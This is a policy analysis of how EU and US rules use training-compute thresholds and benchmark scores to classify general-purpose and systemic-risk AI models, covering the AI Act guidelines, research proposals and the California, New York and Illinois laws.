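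Recitals 98 and 99 also help to interpret "significant generality". Under recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale, "should be considered" general and competent enough. This makes size and training technique relevant to the definition, much as recital 12 makes techniques relevant to the definition of an AI system. A smaller model, or one trained differently, can still qualify by its abilities. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they produce text, audio, images or video flexibly enough to suit many tasks. Neither recital specifies how much data is "large" or how to measure generality.

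### From 10^22 to 10^23 operations

In April 2025, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, proposed a numerical test in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025). It would presume that a model was general-purpose if the model could generate text or images and its training had taken more than 10^22 FLOP. The office considered benchmarks "still too immature" for classifying models reliably. It conceded that compute was an imperfect proxy, but thought it the best metric available for legal certainty.

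The final guidelines, published in July 2025, raised the threshold tenfold. The European Commission now treats a model as indicatively general-purpose if it meets both of these conditions:

- Its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP.
- It can generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text.

Recital 98 sets a minimum number of parameters but no minimum amount of data. The compute threshold implies one for a model of a given size. For a model with a billion parameters, 10^22 FLOP corresponds to about 1.7 trillion tokens of text and 10^23 FLOP to about 17 trillion. By raising the threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, the Commission in effect decided that "a large amount of data" meant ten times as much as it had first proposed.

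The AI Office had based its figure on four models, which ranged from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission later explained that those below 10^23 FLOP included several that universities or non-profit laboratories had trained purely for research, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The final list has eight models, from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Discounting such research models is a reasonable way to spare academics, but it has little to do with generality, because a model's abilities do not depend on who trained it.

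The criterion also gives different results from recital 98 for some models. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters, nearly four times the recital's minimum, but falls below 10^23 FLOP of training compute, while another meets that threshold with only 600 million parameters.

The result can also depend on the method used to estimate compute. The Commission put a billion-parameter model at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 370,000 hours of chip time and an assumption that the chips ran at half their peak speed. By the standard formula, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, three times the largest dataset on the list. The size and chip hours match Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta said it had trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. With that figure, the formula gives about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Developers may use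 either method if they judge the result accurate to within 30 per cent, but these two estimates differ by a factor of about nine, so they cannot both be that accurate.

For the 10^23 test, developers count only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. They can leave out the compute used to generate synthetic training data, although some of that compute counts towards the higher threshold for systemic risk.

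The Commission chose the output types based on how much each lets a model do. It thought language gave models the widest range of abilities, because they can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It included text-to-image and text-to-video models because they can produce many kinds of visual content, though it acknowledged that their abilities are usually narrower.

### Specialised models above the threshold

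The criterion indicates only whether a model is likely to be general-purpose. A model that meets it but, "exceptionally", lacks generality or broad competence is not general-purpose. The guidelines illustrate this with several models, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

| What the model does | Does it meet the criterion? | Is it general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Generates text after training on a broad range of writing | Yes | Probably |
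| Transcribes speech | Yes | No |
| Reads text aloud | Yes | No |
| Composes songs from prompts and lyrics | Yes | No |
| Makes sound effects and some incoherent speech | Yes | No |
| Sharpens images or fills in missing parts | Yes, according to the Commission | No |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | No | No |

Each "No" in the last column is based on the assumption that the model can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. If a model trained to transcribe speech could also answer questions and write programs, the developer could not rely on its original purpose to exclude the model from the definition.

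In the entry for sharpening and repairing images, the Commission says these models meet the criterion because they generate images, but the final wording covers only images generated from text. The reasoning probably dates from the April draft, which covered any model that could generate images. The models are too narrow to qualify in any case.

In April, the AI Office said that a developer could rebut the presumption if, for example, its model was trained only on code and so could only write code. The final guidelines omit that example and specify that "text" includes code. It is debatable whether coding is one task or many, since a program can analyse data, control a machine or solve a mathematical problem.

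There is also an exception for models below the threshold, which are general-purpose if they display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission gives no example of such a model. Its one example of a text model below the threshold, trained with 10^22 FLOP, does not qualify because it cannot perform a wide range of tasks. The closest example was in the April draft, which described a speech model that had enough compute but did not produce the kind of output the criterion required. The model still counted as general-purpose because benchmarks showed that it could do about as much as general-purpose text models. The final criterion includes speech, which made that example unnecessary.

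A small model distilled from a much larger one is a plausible candidate today. The computation that trained the larger model did not update the smaller model's parameters, so none of it counts towards 10^23.

A model below the compute threshold can still meet the definition if it is capable enough, and one above it can fall outside if it is not, so a developer cannot avoid the definition just by stopping a training run early. In practice, compute will probably settle most cases, because a developer can calculate it, while nobody has fixed a measure of "significant generality" that would show when a model below the threshold qualifies.

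### When somebody modifies a model

Many firms take an existing model and train it further on their own data. The Act does not specify when such a firm becomes the provider of a new model. In the Commission's view, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Since that is hard to judge, the guidelines again use compute as an indicator. They treat the firm as a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

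Suppose the original has 8 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

- Original training compute: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP
- One third of that: 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP

If a firm adjusts all the parameters, it reaches this limit after training on another 5 trillion tokens. A firm that trains the model on 100 million tokens of its own documents uses about 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 1/50,000 of the limit.

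If a firm does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the firm uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, that is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. In the example above, the firm would reach the limit after about 700 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. The firm faces this limit, about seven times lower, even though the original developer may be the one withholding the compute figure.

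The April draft set a fixed limit of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for modifying any general-purpose model without systemic risk. But training a larger model on the same amount of text takes more compute, so modifications of large models would have reached the fixed limit with less text. The relative limit treats models of different sizes alike. The Commission expected few current modifications to exceed it and described the rule as mainly forward-looking. A firm that does exceed it usually has duties only for its own changes, such as documenting the new training data.

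The amount of compute used to modify a model is a weak guide to how much the model changes. A short training run can remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests, while a long one on familiar material may change little. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) discusses comparing the abilities of the original and modified models, or their answers to the same questions. Either comparison would measure the change the Commission cares about, but the modifier would have to test both models.

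### Measuring generality directly

Burden and colleagues propose a similar alternative for the main definition, which would replace the compute threshold and the list of outputs with a test of what the model can do. The Joint Research Centre said that the group of outside experts behind this study and five related ones had also informed the July guidelines, though the proposals are not the Commission's policy.

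Burden and colleagues started from a list of 14 abilities partly inspired by the theory of human intelligence behind the AGI score, and chose four broad domains:

- Attention and search: finding relevant information.
- Comprehension and expression: understanding ideas and putting them into words or another form.
- Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction: generalising from examples and instructions.
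- Quantitative and logical reasoning.

The test would work as follows:

1. Assessors exclude any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. This would rule out a weather model or a chess program without any calculation of compute.
2. They give the remaining models a large set of questions. The recommended set has more than 16,000, which come from existing benchmarks. A language model has already rated how much of each ability every question demands, using detailed written criteria.
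3. For each domain, they find the level of difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. They set aside questions that are harder in some other respect, so that a difficult calculation does not distort the score for comprehension.
4. They combine the scores, either by averaging them or by requiring a pass in a certain number of domains.

Burden and colleagues also want to tie the scale to human performance. About one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question, for example. At level 5, assessors would need to test around 100,000 people to expect one correct answer, so they would have to extrapolate from easier questions.

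The study lets regulators choose the pass mark but shows the effects of different choices. The scores below are arithmetic means on the existing scale, before any adjustment to human performance.

| Model | Score | General-purpose at 3.5? | General-purpose at 4.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 2.85 | No | No |
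| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No |
| Qwen 14B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 4.13 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes |

The choice between arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means made little difference for these models, but the choice of pass mark mattered a lot. Burden and colleagues say that GPT-4o qualifies at a pass mark of 4.0, but in their table it scores just below that. Llama 3.1 405B would also fail. Meta reported training that model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that it belongs to the systemic-risk category, which is reserved for the most capable general-purpose models.

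Part of the problem is that the scores measure how well a model answers hard questions more than the breadth of what it can do. A small model trained to reason through such questions can outscore GPT-4o without being useful for more kinds of work. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores below both pass marks, although people used it to translate, write essays and program. To cover models like it, a regulator would need a much lower pass mark or a different way of measuring breadth.

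Burden and colleagues found that ability generally rises with training compute, but their charts place every Llama model below 10^23 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of several hundred for the largest one. The general trend may still hold, but the charts cannot show whether 10^23 FLOP is a sensible threshold.

A capability test would be most useful for the exceptions in the guidelines, where a developer must already argue about generality without an agreed measure. It would be less convenient as a replacement for the compute threshold, because developers can't test a model until it exists. To prevent deliberate underperformance, the study recommends controlled testing with restricted access to the questions.

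### The guidelines in 2026

The European Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines by early December 2026. Like the guidelines on the definition of an AI system, they are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It can amend or withdraw them, and might use benchmarks to classify models in future.

Providers of models that meet the definition can now be fined for breaking the EU's rules, which became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office expected providers to have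 already checked their models against the criteria. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

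## The EU compute threshold for systemic risk

The AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Article 51 of the Act determines which models these are. It starts from a capability-based definition and uses training compute as a shortcut:

1. A model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
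2. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has such capabilities.
3. The provider can contest the presumption. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), it has to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk.
4. The European Commission can designate other models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, including the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools the model can use.
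5. The Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act when this is necessary "to reflect the state of the art". It can add benchmarks in the same way.

The most advanced models change every few months, but the threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission amends it. GPT-4 was the most advanced model of early 2023. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4, but no better than it, would be far behind today's most advanced models. The law would still presume that it has high-impact capabilities.

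### Just above and just below the threshold

If company A trains a model with 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP and company B trains one with 9.9 × 10^24, company A must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It also cannot use the partial exemption for free, open-source models. Company B has only the ordinary duties for general-purpose models.

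The two models differ by 2 per cent in training compute, far less than the 30 per cent error that the Commission's guidelines allow. Whether a model crosses the threshold can therefore depend on how the company counts its compute. The total includes all computation intended to improve the model before release, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning, so a company near the threshold can dispute several items.

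Company B's model could still legally count as having systemic risk, because a model that matches the most advanced ones has high-impact capabilities whatever its training compute. But the Commission does not appear to have adopted any benchmarks for deciding whether a model matches them. Unless the Commission designates company B's model, the company has little reason to conclude that the extra duties apply.

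One advantage of the compute threshold is early warning. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, estimated that developers usually know one to three weeks before the main training run begins whether it will exceed the threshold. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before there is anything to test.

### How many models have crossed 10^25

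According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the first model trained with at least 10^25 FLOP was GPT-4, in March 2023. Epoch AI has since identified 33 models that it thinks reached this threshold. The table sorts them by announcement date.

| Period | Models announced | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 4 |
| 2024 | 17 | 21 |
| First half of 2025 | 12 | 33 |

Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models, so the total for mid-2025 might be as high as 55. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and calls ten speculative. It tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores by applying it to models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the real figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so a regulator that relied on the estimate would have wrongly placed the model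 above the threshold.

The list's newest models date from mid-2025, and Epoch AI does not appear to have published a later count. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. In April 2026, the legal news service MLex reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi, 2026).

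Larger computing clusters explain much of the growth. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If it reaches 40 per cent of that speed in practice, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds:

- With 2,048 such chips, about the number that DeepSeek used for its V3 model, the run would take about 20 weeks.
- With 100,000 chips, the size that xAI's cluster in Memphis reached in July 2024, it would take about three days.

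### Why the same compute buys more ability each year

Developers also keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute, through better data, network designs and training methods. This is called algorithmic progress. The table shows how it would affect a threshold set in 2023 if it cut the compute needed for any given ability to a third every year.

| Year | FLOP needed to match a 10^25 model from 2023 | FLOP needed in 2023 to match this year's 10^25 model |
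|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^25 |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^26 |

By 2026, a developer could stay just below the threshold and still build a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP to train in 2023, about 13 times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier, after training it with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold and more than eleven times as much as DeepSeek-V3 used. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, ran both models on four benchmarks, and DeepSeek-V3 did better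 on all of them. Comparing the two models overstates the speed of progress, because Meta chose a conventional design that sends every token through every parameter, although more efficient designs already existed.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro came even closer to the threshold in 2026 and may have crossed it late in its training. DeepSeek estimated that the model trailed the best models by a few months, so on a strict reading of the legal test it may not have had high-impact capabilities. Yet it was far more capable than most of the models on Epoch AI's list, all of which the law presumes to have such capabilities.

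The threshold is also harder to enforce because compute does not fully determine ability. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for the compute its developer reports, since the developer may have understated the figure. This check would have flagged DeepSeek-V3, but its developer may have just trained it efficiently.

### Whether to raise or lower the threshold

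Whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. To keep covering the same level of ability, the Commission would have to lower it as training became more efficient. In the example above, it would now be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than four times the figure at which the Commission treats a model as general-purpose, so the category for the most capable models would include a large share of ordinary ones.

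For the threshold to keep covering only the leading models, the Commission would have to raise it as training runs grew. The compute used to train notable models rose four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. The Act's definition refers to the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues give further reasons. The AI Office can assess only a limited number of models, and a given ability may become less dangerous as society adapts to it.

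They recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, reviewed twice a year, to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate, only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26. But *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

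Erben and colleagues also consider tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. The largest run on Epoch AI's list is Grok-3's, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold would therefore have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 and would have covered six of the 25 models. As larger models were trained, the threshold would rise without further legislation. But a developer could not tell whether a planned model was covered without knowing how much compute its largest rival had used, and few companies publish that.

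Raising the threshold would leave efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3 even further below it. The Commission would then depend more on its power to designate models individually, which takes more work than checking their training compute.

### The dispute over updating it

In February 2025, well before the Commission could enforce the threshold, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) said that efficiency gains and new training methods undermined compute thresholds and that the Commission was under-resourced.

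Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that by July, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Epoch AI's list includes two models from the French company Mistral, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 would exempt both. Firms with older or less efficient models have the most to gain from an increase, since their models can exceed the threshold without being among the most capable.

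Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision and a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission's guidelines from the same month already let providers contest it. A rebuttal helps only with models that are above the threshold but weaker than their compute suggests. Developers of strong models below the threshold have no reason to come forward.

The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the Act, and it planned to brief member states on a possible change in September 2025. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update by April.

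Parliament and the member states amended the Act on 29 May 2026, as the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) shows. The amending law postponed rules for high-risk systems and added new prohibitions, but the European Commission's text of the Act as of 27 July shows no change to Article 51.

The AI Office began enforcing the rules on 2 August. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, including cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

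As of early December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission does not appear to have designated any model by decision. So in practice, a model's status depends on its training compute and on whether its provider contests the presumption.

### A single score from many benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues, writing for the Joint Research Centre, proposed a way to measure high-impact capabilities directly. Their method combines many benchmarks into one score with principal components analysis, a statistical technique that summarises several related measurements in fewer numbers. They tried it on 33 models and four benchmarks:

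- MMLU-Pro: a revised version of MMLU, with ten possible answers to each question and a more accurate answer key.
- GPQA-diamond: science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour.
- MATH level 5: the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics.
- HumanEval: short programming tasks.

The analysis treats each model as a point in a space with four axes, one per benchmark. It puts the axes on a common scale by subtracting the average result on each benchmark and dividing by a measure of the spread of results. It then finds the line along which the points are most spread out. A model's score is its position on that line. Since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, this line accounted for 69 per cent of the variation among the models.

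The calculation reduces to one formula, in which each result is a fraction between 0 and 1:

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

DeepSeek-V3 got 0.763, 0.551, 0.662 and 0.884 on the four benchmarks. Its score is therefore 1.98 + 1.80 + 1.52 + 1.75 − 5.25, or about 1.8. To set the pass mark, a regulator picks a reference model it considers just advanced enough to qualify. As an illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, which gives a pass mark of 0.99.

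The table compares some of their scores with training compute. The compute figures come from Epoch AI, except for DeepSeek-V3's, which is the estimate above.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Score | Reaches 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | No estimate | Probably not | 3.11 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 1.83 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | 1.78 | Yes |
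| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | 1.11 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.99 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.52 | No |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.49 | No |

The two definitions give different results for five of these seven models. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest score of all 33, yet Epoch AI thinks it is probably below the compute threshold because it is small. Epoch AI inferred the compute of the two Claude models and GPT-4o from benchmark results, so those rows are not an independent comparison. The figures for DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 405B were not inferred this way, and the definitions give different results for all three.

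The method does not depend much on the choice of benchmarks. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed any one of the four, about 4 per cent of model pairs changed order. Removing two changed the order of up to 10 per cent. The four benchmarks also had nearly equal weights, so a plain average would rank the models similarly and be easier to explain to a court.

### What the score needs that compute does not

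In an earlier paper, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that compute is the most suitable measure for choosing which models to examine further, partly because regulators can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. A benchmark score comes only after training, so it gives regulators and developers no early warning.

The score also depends on the testing procedure. DeepSeek-R1 is DeepSeek-V3 with further training in reasoning, but it scored −2.66 and came 31st out of 33. It kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledged the fault and presented their table only as an illustration. To prevent such errors, they want the regulator to prescribe the exact procedure, including the instructions to the model and the number of runs.

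A developer could also make its model do badly on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid companies to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the result, and would use the regulator's own result if it was substantially better than the company's. They also expect low scores to put off customers, but that deterrent is weak if the company can advertise its model with other benchmarks.

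The benchmarks and the pass mark also need updating. Any model with perfect results on all four benchmarks would score 4.90, so the formula cannot distinguish between such models. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought HumanEval might already be saturated in May 2025. They had used GPT-4o as the reference model for February 2025, but by July they considered OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. They recommend an update every six months and suggest adding tests in which models work as agents on software and machine-learning tasks.

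Such upkeep is feasible. According to its *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, Epoch AI has run its own composite score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, since October 2025, and introduced it because individual benchmarks kept saturating. But the maintainers of a research index can change it whenever they see fit, while a legal pass mark that changes every six months can alter a company's duties even if its model stays the same. Under the proposal, a model that falls below a raised pass mark would no longer count as having high-impact capabilities.

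Hobbhahn and colleagues would test in stages to limit the cost. A model that scored less than 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro, for example, would need no further tests. They also suggest avoiding any benchmark that costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes one engineer more than three days. These limits are low for a company that can afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, but the score would also apply to developers with much smaller budgets, because it is meant to find capable models whatever their compute.

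### Safety benchmarks and reach

General ability is itself only a proxy for risk, since a model could be excellent at mathematics and know little about viruses. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes combining a capability trigger with benchmarks for particular dangers, including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Only models that passed a general capability threshold, or that developers intended for high-risk uses, would take the more expensive tests.

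Such tests would be more closely related to what the law is meant to prevent than compute or mathematics scores are. But they are less mature, and the study recommends incentives to develop better ones. Until better tests exist, a low result may mean only that the test missed a dangerous ability.

Another possible trigger is a model's reach, which *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025) defines as the number of people who interact with the model directly. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, its lead authors, Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, argue that even a model that is not advanced can harm society simply because many people use it. For example, a slight political bias matters little in a model with a thousand users but could matter a great deal in one that a hundred million people consult. Neither a compute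 threshold nor a capability score would single out such a model.

The Act already allows for this concern. Annex XIII includes the number of users among its criteria. The annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once a provider has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could therefore designate a popular model without new legislation.

Röttger and Hovy's proposal would add thresholds above which providers must report how many people use a model through its own interface or through other companies' software. A provider can count the accounts on its own website, but it may not know how many people use a product that another company has built on its model. If the provider publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without informing it. Reach also becomes known only after release, so a rule based on it can add duties for a model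 already in use, but a developer cannot know in advance whether those duties will apply.

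## The 10^26 threshold in US orders and state laws

American rules set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. The number comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. By then the threshold had appeared in state bills, and California and New York have since made it law.

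### The mixed definition in Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report to the government on how they trained "dual-use foundation models", who held the weights, and how the models did in tests for dangerous abilities. The order uses definitions based on architecture, capabilities and training compute.

| Part of the order | Kind of definition | What it covered |
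|---|---|---|
| Trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision, with at least tens of billions of parameters | Architecture | The large language models of the time, but not small models, however capable |
| Performs very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or "could be easily modified" to do so | Capability | Models that could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, automate cyberattacks or evade human control by deception |
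| More than 10^26 operations | Compute | Any model of that size, whatever it could do |
| More than 10^23 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Compute and type of data | Specialised models of DNA or proteins |

The order's thresholds were to apply only until the Department of Commerce set technical conditions for reporting, which it was told to update regularly. Because the thresholds were based on compute, a company could find out whether it had to report without first deciding if its model might help someone build a weapon.

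The capability part was the hardest to apply before training, but it was the only part that addressed safeguards. A model with a dangerous ability still counted even if it had safeguards against dangerous requests.

The biological threshold covered models that the main definition would have excluded. By the standard formula, training a protein model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of sequence data takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations. Its developer would have had to report it, although the model has too few parameters for the main definition and its training data are hardly "broad".

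The general threshold was about five times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so it was aimed at the next generation of models. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would need 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, and about 29 days at 40 per cent of that speed. The two models that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations both came out after the order was revoked. But the order's reporting duty also applied to planned training runs, so it could have produced reports before any such model existed.

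### The threshold in state law

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that mostly requires developers to publish information and report incidents. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and an amendment in March 2026 made it similar to SB 53, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The table draws on the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the copy of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the amending bill from the New York State Senate.

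| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations and a cost of $100 million | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| What counts towards it | Training; a modified model could also be covered if a third party spent $10 million on it | The original training run, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | As in SB 53 |
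| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year, for the heavier duties | As in SB 53 |
| Who may change the definition | A state agency, by yearly regulation, with a new board's approval | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | The legislature; a state office may recommend changes from 2028 |

Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two state laws as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois goes further by requiring "large frontier developers" to have an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

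SB 1047's cost condition would have narrowed its scope as computing got cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million, which is above the bill's $100 million threshold. If the price fell to $1.40 an hour, the same run would cost $97 million and the bill would not cover it. SB 53 has no such condition, so cheaper chips will bring more developers within its scope.

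SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" in nearly the same words as the EU's definition of an AI system, including the troublesome verb "infer". The verb matters much less in California, because the 10^26-operation threshold excludes simple models such as logistic regressions. A model must also be a "foundation model", which means it is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

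The executive order included dangerous capabilities in its definition, whereas the law covers them in developers' duties. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk", such as contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law thus uses compute to determine which models a company must assess, and leaves the company to judge what those models can do.

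### Newsom's objection to SB 1047

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that the bill would miss dangerous models and cover harmless activity. He wrote that "smaller, specialized models" might prove as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so, and that the bill would give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. He wanted rules to consider whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or worked in a high-risk setting.

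The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, answered that nobody could enforce limits on how people used a system once a developer had built it unsafely. This is a good reply when users can download the weights or thieves can steal them. It is weaker when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can monitor customers' use and cut off their access.

The objection about small models is sound, but it supports adding to the threshold, as the executive order did for biological data, more than abandoning it. SB 53 also misses some models that matter. It excludes a model trained only on DNA, even one that takes more than 10^26 operations, because the law does not count it as a foundation model. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that new legislation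 may then be needed. The main change by the time Newsom signed was a lighter burden, and errors in scope do less harm when a law requires reports than when it imposes strict safety standards.

### California's first review of the definitions

An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Lawmakers removed this power and asked the Department of Technology for yearly recommendations instead, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that only the legislature can adopt them. California's threshold is therefore harder to change than the EU's, which the European Commission can amend by delegated act.

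The department must advise on the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether a developer can tell before training if it will be covered, how simple this is to work out, and whether outsiders can check it. The first two factors favour compute, but the third counts against it because outsiders' estimates are often very rough. The department must also follow any federal definition, as far as that fits the law's purpose.

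No recommendation appears to have come out by early December 2026. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited comments until 1 June. The first report is due on 1 January 2027. As of August, its entry in the State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed nothing filed.

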